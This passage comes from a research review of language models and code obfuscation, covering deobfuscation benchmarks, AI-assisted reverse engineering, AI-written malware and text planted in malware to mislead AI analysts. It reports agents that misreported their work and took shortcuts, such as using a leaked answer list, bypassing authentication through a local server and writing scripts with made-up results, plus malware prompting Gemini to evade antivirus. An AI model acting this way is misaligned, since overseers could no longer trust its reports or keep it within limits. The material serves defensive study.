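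| Opaque predicates | 75.0% | 78.1% | 61.7 | 68.0 |

The extra information raised the behaviour score for all three models on every technique. Its effect on compilation was less consistent. With opaque predicates, the number of programs from the smallest model that compiled fell from 17 to 11 out of 33. Each percentage is based on 32 or 33 test programs, so the rise from 93.8 to 96.9 per cent represents one additional program.

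The behaviour score is also an indirect measure. It compares the number of test inputs that KLEE generates for the original program and for the model's version, because programs that behave alike should have similar numbers of paths. But programs that behave differently can have the same number of paths. For example, a function that adds 20 per cent tax and one that adds 5 per cent each have one path, so they would score as equivalent.

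Feng and Saha ran KLEE on the original, unobfuscated programs. An analyst could not do this, because an analyst has only the obfuscated program, on which symbolic execution is slower and more likely to fail. Feng and Saha also left out programs with too many paths for KLEE to handle. Their results therefore show that a model can use exact information about a program's behaviour, but not that defenders can obtain it from malware.

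Compilation rates were a poor guide to whether the models' code behaved correctly. Without fine-tuning and given only the code, GPT-4.1-mini produced versions that compiled 88 to 94 per cent of the time, but their behaviour scores were only 39 to 52. After fine-tuning on the code alone, its behaviour scores rose for all four techniques, although fewer programs compiled for three of them. Readability scores were also a poor guide, since the smallest model wrote the least accurate code for most techniques but always scored higher for readability than GPT-4.1-mini.

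### Programs that run on an invented processor

Some commercial protection products go further than these techniques by translating a program into instructions for a processor that doesn't exist and adding an interpreter to run them. An analyst must work out what each instruction means before reading the program. Malware writers use this kind of obfuscation too.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models could work out the instructions of three such products. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 65 to 75 per cent of the instructions in Code Virtualizer, 44 to 77 per cent in VMProtect, and only 30 to 41 per cent in Themida.

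These rates are impressive for instructions that appear in no public manual, but they would leave many gaps in the analysis of a real program. If a model has a 75 per cent chance of interpreting each instruction correctly, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of interpreting every instruction correctly in a function that uses ten different ones. An analyst might still infer the function's purpose from those it interpreted correctly.

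The researchers also trained smaller open-weight models, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reward depended partly on whether the model identified the obfuscation technique and partly on how it graded its own reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 43.5 to 59.4 per cent on Code Virtualizer and from 32.9 to 49.8 per cent on VMProtect, although its training had included neither product. On Themida it reached 14.5 per cent. Defenders could run such a model on their own computers, but the same ability would help people reverse-engineer legitimate protected software.

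### Reverse engineers with and without AI

The experiments described so far tested models on their own. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 people, 24 novices and 24 experts by their own description. Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, a server with a custom protocol and an encrypted file manager, and had AI assistance for only one of them, chosen at random. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet provided the assistance, which included summaries, suggested names and a chat window. Participants could read the code in a standard reverse-engineering tool but could not run it.

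The researchers scored each participant's written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, an improvement that the paper gives as about 98 per cent, calculated before rounding. Experts improved slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts, but this doesn't prove that they were equally good, because groups of 24 are too small to reveal modest differences.

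The size of the novices' gain is uncertain for another reason. Elsewhere in the paper, Basque and colleagues give the novices' average rate without AI as 0.06 points per minute. From there, a rise to 0.07 would be an improvement of only about a sixth. Novices gained more than experts with either starting rate, but the claim that AI doubled novices' rate of understanding depends on the lower one.

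AI helped most with code the models had seen before. Experts with AI took far less time than those without it on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, but more time on two functions written specially for the programs. The models correctly named the functions with known algorithms 85 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for people. People did slightly better on the other functions, but the difference was not significant.

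How participants used the model's help mattered more than how often they asked for it. The ten best performers asked about half as many questions per function as the ten worst, and most of them asked when they first looked at a function rather than on later visits. Participants who wrote more names and comments themselves tended to understand the program better, while those the model inserted made no measurable difference. Working out a good name may be part of how a person understands the code.

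Participants made mistakes equally often with and without AI. Of their 96 explanations, ten in each condition contained a misunderstanding. But only participants with AI described things that did not exist. Three of them, working on different functions, received model output that wrongly reported a buffer overflow, a common kind of security flaw. They spent more than three times as long as average on those functions. People who prompted the model to look for flaws also tended to understand the program less well.

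The two programs contained encryption and compression but no traditional obfuscation such as flattening, so the study can't show whether AI helps people undo it. In a survey for the same project, 153 practitioners reported that models were less useful on code that was large, obfuscated or heavily mathematical. The study also barred participants from running the programs, a method that malware analysts rely on. It didn't test whether stronger models might help experts more, or whether obfuscation might reduce the benefit to novices.

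AI has also helped people with other security work. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), an experiment with 58 people, found that working with a language model helped participants raise fewer false alarms when looking for phishing and miss fewer attacks when looking for intrusions. They also did better when they later worked alone. These tasks are quite different from reverse engineering, and the study offers no evidence about obfuscated code.

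### Reading compared with writing

These results and the earlier ones don't show that models now read obfuscated code better than they write it, because the languages and techniques differ and a behaviour score isn't a share of working programs. GPT-4.1-mini appears in both sets of experiments. Nikiema and colleagues found it fairly reliable at renaming variables but poor at encrypting strings, while Feng and Saha got fairly good behaviour scores from it at deobfuscation.

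Whether models are better at reading obfuscated code than writing it also depends on what counts as reading. If explaining the code is enough, the leading models of early 2026 did nearly as well with common obfuscation as without it, and no published test shows them writing obfuscated code comparably well. There is no good evidence that models are better at reading if they must produce a clean program that does exactly what the original did. Several strong models of 2025 did poorly on BinDeobfBench, and no study covered here ran the latest models of late 2026 on either task.

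A partly correct result from a language model is more useful to an analyst trying to understand malware than to a criminal trying to rewrite it. An analyst who learns that a program probably encrypts files can prioritise it and look for the relevant code, even if the model has some details wrong. A few wrong details in the criminal's rewritten program may stop it from working.

Checking the result, though, is easier for the criminal, who has the original program and can discard any rewrite that fails a test. The analyst doesn't have the original, but can run the obfuscated program and the model's clean version in a sandbox on the same inputs. This comparison works well for a self-contained function such as the tax example, but is harder with malware that waits for a command from a server or behaves differently when it detects a sandbox.

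An analyst can't test a model's summary or verdict by running it, and has to compare it with the code or with the program's recorded behaviour instead. Errors here do the most damage, because the analyst may rely on the model's answer and look no further. If a model wrongly judges a program harmless, no crash or failed test will reveal the mistake. Malware writers can try to cause such errors, for instance by including text addressed to an AI analyst.

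## Experiments on protecting proprietary code from AI analysis

A company that sells software gives every customer a copy of a program whose code it wants to keep secret. A competitor used to need a skilled reverse engineer and a lot of time to take the program apart. Now the competitor can give it to an AI agent, a language model that runs tools, reads their output and decides what to try next.

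The best agents already explain small, unobfuscated programs well. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave nine models the server and the encrypted file manager from the experiment by Basque and his co-authors. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 explained both programs about as well as the best human analysts, and were very unlikely to score more than one point lower out of seven. Size is still an obstacle. Of the 4,000 real programs that Doria and colleagues also measured, between 1.9 and 39.1 per cent, depending on the group, were too long for a model to take in at once, even with room for a million tokens (short pieces of text). Specialised code is also harder for models. In *CREBench* (2026), a set of 432 tasks on cryptographic programs, the best of eight models averaged 64 points out of 100, while human experts averaged 92.

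*CREBench* leaves heavy obfuscation for future work. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that many studies of compiled code exclude obfuscated programs because models struggle with them, although commercial software often uses obfuscation. Companies that sell software protection have run some of the missing tests.

### Recovering hidden strings

Salim (2026) describes an experiment at Quarkslab, a security company that develops software protection. At the beginning of the year, a customer had told the company that language models had made obfuscation pointless, and shown it a model recovering hidden strings from one of the customer's protected libraries.

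The researchers wrote two small programs, one with three pieces of text to find and one with six, and compiled each in several versions, from unprotected to heavily protected. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to recover the text and write a script that could repeat the recovery. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in most sessions and Opus 5 in later ones. It had 80 minutes. The researchers would have considered the protection successful if the agent ran out of time, gave up or settled on a wrong answer.

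The agent looked for the routine that decoded the text, copied out or ran just that part, and read the result, without ever undoing the obfuscation. In the flattened tax function, this would mean ignoring the loop and the opaque predicate and shifting each character of "Upubm;!" back by one.

The agent could recover the secret text from protected code, taking about 45 minutes on average. Salim concludes that obfuscation isn't broken, because the agent did not deobfuscate anything, but for the customer, the protection delayed the loss of the secret rather than preventing it. Salim expects AI to matter mainly through volume, since agents can work on many programs in parallel and overnight.

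He gives no success rates, and three failures in the experiment would make any rate hard to trust. The researchers accidentally left the list of answers in one workspace. The agent found it, returned the correct strings and fluently described a decryption it had never carried out. In another test, with an Android app, the agent failed to get past the app's authentication, noticed that the server was running on the same computer, and read what it needed from there.

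The agent also mistook the program's protections for signs of malware. Some versions of the test program checked whether someone was observing them and tried to hide these checks, as malware often does. In its reports, the agent compared the program to spyware and to malware that takes orders from a remote server, occasionally citing invented evidence. The reports sounded equally confident whether right or wrong.

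Finally, some of the scripts worked as described, but others misrepresented how the agent had got its answer. Some were described as emulating the program but only printed the text, which the agent had worked out in another way. A few contained a made-up result, sometimes carried over from an earlier session with the same hidden text. Two scripts for the tax function show how easy the difference is to miss.

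```python
def decode(stored):
    return "".join(chr(ord(c) - 1) for c in stored)

def pretend(stored):
    return "Total: "
```

An agent that decodes the stored text "Upubm;!" and an agent that guesses the original can both return "Total: ". If the tester hides "Sum: " instead, which is stored as "Tvn;!", only the agent that decodes it gives the right answer. To measure how well its protection works, a company therefore has to change the hidden text between tests and read the agent's log as well as its report.

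### Rebuilding working code

Promon's *The State of Code Obfuscation Against AI* (2026) does give success rates. Promon sells obfuscation, and the report's web version ends with an invitation to book a meeting, so the company benefits if readers conclude they need more protection.

The researchers wrote 200 C programs of 15 to 70 lines and obfuscated them with Obfuscator-LLVM, an open-source tool. They compiled every program for x86 processors, which run most desktop computers and servers, and for ARM processors, which run nearly all phones. They then asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write a clean C program that did the same thing as each original. The models worked from assembly code or, for ARM only, from a decompiler's pseudocode. An answer succeeded only if it compiled and gave exactly the right output on every test. The table shows the average success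 rate.

| Obfuscation | ARM pseudocode | ARM assembly | x86 assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 63.7 | 74.0 |
| Substituted instructions | 77.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| Misleading extra branches | 73.6 | 45.2 | 60.0 |
| Control-flow flattening | 55.0 | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| Flattening and extra branches | 42.4 | 21.0 | 32.8 |
| All three | 26.1 | 8.5 | 20.6 |

Against all three techniques, the best models still rebuilt between 20 and 36 per cent of the programs from x86 assembly. From ARM assembly, models rebuilt 8.5 per cent on average, and the best rebuilt 24 per cent. Promon concludes that phone apps are better protected, probably because models are trained on less ARM code.

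That conclusion holds only for a copier who works from assembly. With pseudocode, the average on ARM rises to 26.1 per cent, which is higher than on x86 assembly, and Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 50 per cent. The researchers produced the pseudocode with Ghidra, a free tool, so a copier has little reason not to use it. They did not test x86 pseudocode, so it is unknown which processor's programs are safer from a copier with a decompiler.

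The models got between 21 and 36 per cent of the programs wrong even without obfuscation, so obfuscation didn't cause all the failures. The three techniques together reduced the number of correct answers by about 87 per cent on ARM assembly, 72 per cent on x86 assembly and 67 per cent on ARM pseudocode.

Promon argues that someone copying code can't easily tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. But with short functions such as these, they can run the originals alongside the model's versions and send any differences back for correction, as a malware analyst can. The models in the benchmark had no such feedback, so the figures probably understate what they could achieve with it on programs of this size. Real apps are far larger, which helps the companies that own them.

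### Figures from other groups

Elastic Security Labs belongs to a company that has more to gain from reading obfuscated malware than from selling obfuscation. Before developing their own obfuscation, its engineers had Claude Opus 4.6 look for the password in 20 versions of a small program, 19 of them protected with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. The agent could read the program but not run it. It solved 8 versions: the unprotected one, four of the six with a single technique, and three of the six with two techniques. It solved none of the seven with heavier combinations. Successful attempts cost $2.39 on average, and failed ones cost $4.83.

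Elastic's engineers then applied the most aggressive settings to six of the obfuscated versions the agent had solved. The agent solved all six again, although one cost 4.5 times as much as before. This fits Promon's finding that combining techniques works much better than relying on one. However, a supervising model stopped attempts that seemed to be making no progress, and the engineers think a bigger budget and some guidance might have let the agent solve some of the versions it failed on.

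In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a project with Japanese public funding, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) let agents run the programs too. They took 24 tasks from hacking contests held in 2025, in which the agents had to find a secret text that the program would accept. Individual agents solved between 58 and 79 per cent of the tasks, and together they solved 21 of the 24. Six tasks combined different kinds of protection. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved three of these, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved only one between them. Few human teams had solved the same tasks, so the protection may not be the only reason they were hard.

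These results also cast doubt on Promon's recommendation to invest in techniques that spoil a decompiler's output. When Nishizaka and colleagues removed the decompiler, Claude Code solved 17 tasks instead of 15, and Codex still solved 14. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the same model that did twice as well with pseudocode in Promon's benchmark. An agent that can run a program and write its own analysis tools probably depends less on pseudocode than a model that gets only one attempt at reading the code.

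When the agents failed, it was often because they expected familiar patterns, trusted misleading evidence, lost track of earlier findings or kept to a plan that wasn't working. Salim's agent likewise settled on an explanation early and rarely changed it.

### Obfuscation aimed at AI readers

In *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Altamura (2026) asks what obfuscation must look like once agents do the reverse engineering. Some researchers have started to exploit weaknesses that language models have but people don't. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to make models refuse to analyse a program, or misunderstand it, without changing what the program does. Their method exploits how models process text, as well as the models' safety training, which tends to make them refuse anything that looks dangerous.

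The researchers optimised rewrites of 100 harmless Python programs against three small models and tested them on seven others. They added the percentage of refusals to the percentage of tests that the models' cleaned-up code failed. The total reached about 70 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but was typically 40 to 60 per cent for larger models. GPT-4o refused more than 40 per cent of the time. Some of the test failures may be ordinary mistakes, since models get unprotected code wrong too.

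The rewritten programs passed all their tests and ran as fast as before, though they were about twice as long. It is unclear whether the protection would last. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that someone copying the code could clean it up first or use a model fine-tuned for deobfuscation. One of the small models they tested, CodeGemma, never refused. The models they tested are also old now, and when Elastic's engineers hid instructions to the model in some of their own test programs, none of these instructions misled Claude Opus 4.6. The method also rewrites source code, and compiling a program discards its comments and usually its names, so software shipped as machine code would lose some of the protection.

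*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* examines the drawbacks for people who are entitled to work on protected code. A company may have to maintain an old program when only the obfuscated version survives, or an outside auditor may have access only to obfuscated code. In the experiment, seven models translated protected and unprotected versions of short functions from four programming languages into Python.

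Strong models lost little accuracy when the code was protected. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9 per cent of the plain functions correctly and 90.0 per cent of the protected ones, while Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3 to 90.5 per cent. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, fell from 71.8 to 59.6 per cent. Asking the models to restore readable code before translating it made the results worse for six of the seven. GPT-4.1 recovered 69.8 per cent of the functions it had failed because of the protection, but it then failed 8.4 per cent of the much larger number it had been translating correctly.

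This helps the owner's maintenance tools, but a copier can use the same models. Even CodeCipher, which is designed to hinder language models, barely lowered the seven models' average score on Java functions, from 54.1 per cent without protection to 53.7 per cent. It did make the code harder to restore. Restoration corrected 31.2 per cent of the failures under CodeCipher, compared with 51.7 per cent under random renaming, so the stronger method has a drawback for an owner who expects to need readable code again.

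The experiment did not include flattening or invented processors, which give models much more trouble. An auditor whose model receives only the ARM assembly from Promon's benchmark would do no better than someone trying to copy the code. *The Mythos Era* (Bear, 2026) reports a similar outcome for Thales, which also sells protection. Claude Opus 4.7 used 970 times as many tokens on a protected application as it had needed to analyse the unprotected one, then recommended stopping without having found any vulnerabilities. Bear presents this as a success, but the protection would have hindered a researcher who wanted to report a flaw to the company just as much.

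### Protected software and protected malware

Malware writers can use the same methods. Promon says that sophisticated malware also uses Obfuscator-LLVM, and that one purpose of obfuscation is to "help legitimate software evade detection by malware scanners". An honest company has reason to want this, because a false alarm can stop customers from installing its product, but criminals also want their software to evade scanners.

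Obfuscation aimed at AI readers works regardless of who owns the code. A model that refuses to read a harmless program because it looks dangerous may well refuse to read malware prepared in the same way, leaving the analyst to do the work. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, by Crawford, Phillips and McClure, studies attacks on the kind of agent that malware analysts use. Elastic's engineers expect malware developers to exploit the difference between the cost of running a program and the cost of analysing it. One of their test programs ran in about 55 milliseconds, while the model spent up to $9.67 analysing it without finding the password. The engineers expect this advantage to shrink as agents become better at running the programs they analyse.

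Protection that makes analysis more expensive may hurt malware analysts more than copiers. A copier usually wants one valuable program and can spend a lot on it, whereas a security company must analyze many samples. At Elastic's average, a thousand failed analyses would cost $4,830. But an analyst rarely needs the exact algorithm and can often learn enough by watching the sample run in a sandbox, while a copier who wants a complicated pricing formula may learn little from watching the program return prices.

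Restricting the models would also hinder legitimate users along with the people it targets. If a developer trained its model to refuse to reverse-engineer protected software, copiers would lose a tool, but so would malware analysts, who don't have the author's permission either. If the model refused to obfuscate code, neither criminals nor software companies could use it for that purpose. It is hard to tell from the code which of them is asking. Quarkslab's agent, for example, mistook a protection product for spyware. And a developer's rules on who may use its model can't stop anyone from using an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 instead.

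## AI-obfuscated code found in real attacks

Security companies have found a few malicious programs that attackers apparently obfuscated, or planned to obfuscate, with a language model. Some of these programs were used in real attacks. The companies' reports don't show that obfuscation helped any of them evade a defence that would otherwise have stopped it. But companies mostly report what they caught, and a program that a model has rewritten well may show no sign that a model was used.

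### Malware that asked Gemini for new code

In early June 2025, Google analysts found a program, which they named PROMPTFLUX, that was intended to rewrite itself using Google's language model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described it that November. One version periodically requested code from Gemini to help it evade antivirus products. Another contained an instruction to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. If finished, it would have been metamorphic malware with its rewriting engine on someone else's servers, a possibility that Mohseni and colleagues had explored with MetamorphASM.

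AI was certainly involved, because the program contains the requests to Gemini. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google's analysts found the program by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini.

PROMPTFLUX was probably of little use to its author, who had disabled the function that would have replaced the program with its new version and had not finished other features. Google concluded that the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer, and disabled the assets connected with it. The author was still uploading new versions to VirusTotal, probably to test whether antivirus products detected them.

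A finished version would also have had problems. In the experiments on harmless code, models often broke the programs they rewrote, and on a victim's computer no programmer would be there to notice. If each hourly rewrite had a 90 per cent chance of working and nothing checked the result, only about 8 per cent of copies would still work after a day. With a 99 per cent chance, about 79 per cent would. Each new version also had to keep its Gemini access key and the instructions for the next rewrite, so defenders would have had something constant to search for.

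Google writes in its report summary that attackers "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". This applies to three programs in the report, but not to PROMPTFLUX, which Google labels experimental. One of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model during a live operation. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used it against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used the model to generate commands for collecting documents, not to obfuscate code.

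Google has published two relevant updates since. The February update, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to generate the code that downloads and starts another malicious program. Scanning the original file therefore does not reveal that code. One VirusTotal user had uploaded the samples, and Google suspects they came from a single developer or a small group still testing the idea. At that point, Google had not seen government-backed groups gain any "breakthrough capabilities" from AI.

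Google Threat Intelligence Group's May update, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), lists four malware families with AI-assisted obfuscation, including PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE. It describes HONESTCUE as requesting ways to modify itself. That description fits PROMPTFLUX but contradicts the February account of HONESTCUE.

### Decoy code in attacks on Ukraine

The other two families on that list, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, are better evidence of AI obfuscation in practice, because attackers with suspected links to Russia used them against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of decoy code unrelated to their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for example, includes 32 checks on whether daylight saving time is in effect. In CANFAIL, comments label the unused blocks of code, from which Google infers that the attackers had asked a model for filler.

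The tax function with filler of this kind might look like this:

```python
def add_tax(price):
    # This block is not used by the main logic
    regions = ["north", "south", "east"]
    labels = [r.title() for r in regions]
    # Calculate the total
    tax = price * 20 // 100
    return "Total: " + str(price + tax)
```

The lines about regions don't affect the result but make the function look like part of a sales report. An analyst who reads the first comment, however, knows to skip them. The attackers would probably have noticed such comments in CANFAIL's code if they had read it carefully, so they may have used the model's answer with few changes.

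Google doesn't say whether the decoy code caused any security product to miss either program, or whether it delayed the analysts. Simple scripts can also add filler without a language model, as those behind MetamorphASM did. A model's filler is more coherent and may be more convincing to a classifier or a hurried reader, but Google didn't compare the two.

### A phishing file full of business terms

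On 18 August 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign whose attachment looked like a PDF but was an SVG, an image file that can contain JavaScript. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) reports that the file was disguised with code for a business chart that was invisible on the screen. The attackers had encoded the malicious part as a long series of words such as "revenue" and "shares". A script turned these words back into code that sent the victim's browser to a phishing site.

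The analysts suspected AI because they hadn't seen this method before, so they used Security Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant, to check. It rated the code very likely to have been written by a language model and listed five reasons: the names were long and descriptive with random characters at the end, the structure was needlessly elaborate, the comments were generic and formal, the obfuscation was methodical, and some of the formatting was technically correct but unnecessary.

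This evidence does not prove that the attackers used AI, and Microsoft writes only that they "likely" did. Conventional obfuscators also put random characters into names, and an ordinary program can replace characters with words by following a fixed rule. The formal business language may have been part of the disguise.

Microsoft's email protection still caught the campaign, mainly through signs that the obfuscation had not changed. The sender had addressed the message to itself and hidden the real recipients, the file name imitated a PDF, and the script led to a domain already linked to phishing. The obfuscation was also a warning sign, because most honest senders have no reason to obfuscate an attachment. Microsoft doesn't say whether a product that examined only the file's code would have caught it. Unit 42's experiment, in which rewritten phishing scripts usually evaded a static classifier,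 suggests that some such products might have missed it.

### A script made for one intrusion

Attackers need to rewrite a program only if defenders already know it. In an intrusion on 3 June 2026, the attacker used a script that had probably never existed before. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, describes how the company reconstructed the script from Windows logs. The script was written in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, and listed the users, computers and groups on the victim's network.

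The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had kept sending error messages back to a model until the code ran. The attacker had also left in an example server name that should have been replaced with a real one. The script tried five ways of finding the network's main server, printed its messages in several colours and produced a neat web page summarising the results. Huntress calls it "undeniably AI-generated". The evidence is stronger than in Microsoft's case, mainly because of the example server name, although people also copy templates from websites without filling them in.

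This script was not obfuscated, and Huntress remarks that nothing in it disguised what it did. It was still new to any product that recognises files by their hash, a fingerprint that changes with every edit. But a small edit to an existing script would have achieved the same, so the attacker gained little stealth from using a model. The larger benefit was probably not having to write the script.

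The rest of the attack was conventional. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, ran the script within minutes and brought in a legitimate file-transfer program about half an hour later. *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker then used standard tools to steal data. Huntress is right that monitoring can detect such behaviour however the code is written, but someone has to respond to the alert before the attacker has finished.

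### Text intended for AI analysts

Some malware writers now try to mislead the language models that analysts use. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examines 84 samples from four malware families that contain text addressed to an AI. Cisco Talos, the security research group where Fetterman works, collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026. The text has no effect when the program runs. It may be, for instance, a false statement that the program is harmless. A model that fails to distinguish the analyst's question from the file's contents may treat such text as an instruction.

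The most effective techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of Talos's test runs. That figure doesn't show that any malware escaped a real defender this way. Success probably also depends on how the analysis tool presents the file and which model it uses, since Elastic's hidden instructions never misled Claude Opus 4.6.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the text, because it has to be in plain language for the model to understand it. Attackers also copy from one another, which helps defenders. Over 15 months, Talos found the wording from the first of the four families, unchanged, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers.

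Adding text to malware to mislead a language model is a form of obfuscation, but anyone can write that text by hand, so samples containing it aren't evidence that criminals use models to obfuscate code. They do show that some malware writers expect a model to read their code.

### How analysts infer AI authorship

PROMPTFLUX is unusual because the program itself contains proof that it calls a language model. But a request to a model doesn't prove that the model contributed anything. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises an earlier investigation by Unit 42, which found a data-stealing program whose connection to GPT-3.5 did not work and called it "AI theater".

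The best evidence that AI helped write a program is a record of how it was written, but investigators rarely have one. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* describes an attack on a financial company in which Sophos traced a remote-control program to a public code repository. The repository's history showed an account named "claude" making changes alongside the human developer's account. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* mentions another source, prompt logs that attackers left on computers.

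Usually they have only the code. Some attackers forget to remove obvious traces of the model from it. Arctic Wolf, another security company, has found malware containing the source markers that the Chinese model DeepSeek inserts when it searches the web, and files whose names begin with "deepseek". Someone could fake these traces but would seldom have a reason to, so they are fairly good evidence that a model produced at least part of the file.

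Style is much weaker evidence of AI use, because people also write detailed comments and careless code. TechRadar's *This new PowerShell malware looks like it was written by AI* reports on an earlier case in which researchers suspected AI because every part of a script had a grammatical and very specific comment above it. In another case, Sophos found similarly detailed comments, along with ransomware so crude that it encrypted its own ransom note. Sophos considers this a possible sign of AI but calls the evidence circumstantial.

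Obfuscation can also remove these clues. Here is the line that calculates the tax, first in a style analysts might attribute to a model and then after processing by a deterministic obfuscator.

```python
# Step 1: Calculate the 20% sales tax
sales_tax_amount = price * 20 // 100

b = a * 20 // 100
```

A model or a person writing to teach could have produced the first version, but the second has no features that suggest either. The known cases therefore probably over-represent attackers who left the model's output unchanged.

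Stylistic clues can mislead analysts about whether AI wrote a script. Suppose a model wrote 200 of 1,000 malicious scripts, and a clue occurs in 60 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the 800 that people wrote. An analyst relying on the clue would attribute 200 scripts to AI. The total would be correct, but people would have written 80 of those scripts, and the analyst would have missed 80 that a model wrote. Neither Microsoft nor Huntress reports how often its clues also occur in human code.

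### Twelve samples out of 405

Individual cases can't show how common AI-linked malware is. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) draws on 405 samples from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own analysis service. When analysts searched for the same files in records from customers' computers, they found only 12, or 3 per cent. The company's products raised an alert for all 12, using the same methods that catch conventional malware, including behavioural detection.

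Most of the other 393 files were not attacks. The largest group was demonstrations by researchers, many set up to attack only local computers. One kind of ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody can recover money. Other files came from companies testing their own defences, sometimes with the same sample several times in a short period. A third group was ordinary malware with the name of a popular AI product on it. The number of AI-linked files in public collections is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks.

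But the 12 samples provide little evidence about obfuscation. Unit 42 included any file connected to AI, even if only by name. Eight of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe its developer wrote partly with a language model. (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text but lists eight files, the number needed to reach 12.) Unit 42 also considers the appearance of so many versions within six days a sign of AI assistance. That is weak evidence, because a programmer can easily compile several versions of a program in a day.

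The remaining four were a fake recipe app, a fake Dropbox installer, a data stealer and a program that imitated part of a Chinese security product. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (2026) reports that the last did not depend on AI. Unit 42 included it because attackers distributed it alongside lures that used AI brands. The recipe app was the most widespread of the 12, reaching more than 50 organisations, and appears to have hidden its contents by ordinary packing or encryption. Unit 42 doesn't report that a language model obfuscated any of the 12.

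The perfect detection rate is weak evidence because the sample is so small. If the company's products missed one in five such files, they would still catch 12 in a row about 7 per cent of the time. The eight versions of FunkSec share most of their code, so it may be fairer to count five families instead of 12 files, which would raise that chance to 33 per cent. The result supports the laboratory finding that behavioural detection works well on rewritten code, but it can't establish how often such detection fails.

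### Why other companies' figures differ

Kaspersky's findings from the same month sound more worrying. According to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026), the Russian security company believes language models can write substantial parts of a malicious program and rewrite malware in other programming languages to make it harder to detect. Kaspersky's two examples are FunkSec and RevengeHotels, a 2025 campaign in which attackers used models for parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded further malware.

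Kaspersky's article gives no number of AI-written samples, so it can't contradict Unit 42's count. The two companies agree on FunkSec, which a model probably helped to write and Unit 42's products detected. Kaspersky's warning about rewriting concerns what models can do. The experiments on rewritten malware support that warning, but they don't show how often criminals use models to rewrite malware.

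Between February 2025 and February 2026, Arctic Wolf found 22,331 files in malware collections that matched its rules for traces of AI, about 55 times as many as Unit 42 examined. Signature-based antivirus products had not flagged 39 per cent of these files when the company collected them. New malware getting past signatures may partly explain this, but some of the files couldn't run, for example because the model had invented a component, and failing to flag a broken program doesn't put anyone in danger. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4 per cent of the files to known attackers or targeted attacks. In the company's laboratory tests, its own product blocked most of the samples before they ran.

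Sophos counted attacks instead of files. In the year to the end of June 2026, the company tagged 86 customer cases as involving AI. Of these, 25 turned out to be harmless developer tools that had set off an alarm, and in 27 the connection with AI was incidental. In the other 34, attackers had exploited people's interest in AI, mostly with fake installers for products such as Claude. The company's analysts added four cases from their own investigations. In three of those, none of which had been tagged, the attackers had probably or certainly used AI themselves.

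In one of the three, an attacker used the AI coding tool Cursor to develop and test software for evading detection. A person remained in charge throughout, and Sophos thinks that AI mainly made the work faster. Sophos had not confirmed any case among its customers of malware that queries a model while it runs, as PROMPTFLUX does.

### Attacks that the counts would miss

Unit 42 based its count on records from customers' computers that cover December 2024 to June 2025. They end in the month when Google found PROMPTFLUX, more than a year before the report appeared. On 27 August 2026, the day after SecurityWeek covered the count, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported a much gloomier assessment of AI agents from the same team. Unit 42 has since investigated several attacks that used AI, all too recent for the count to include. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets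 Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes an operation with custom malware, and *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes agents that used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

A security company also sees only what happens on its own customers' computers, and often not on all of them. In the case with the "claude" account, the attacker got in through a device that Sophos was not monitoring, and the company's products reacted only when the attacker moved to protected computers. Organisations without such protection are missing from these figures, although they are probably easier to attack.

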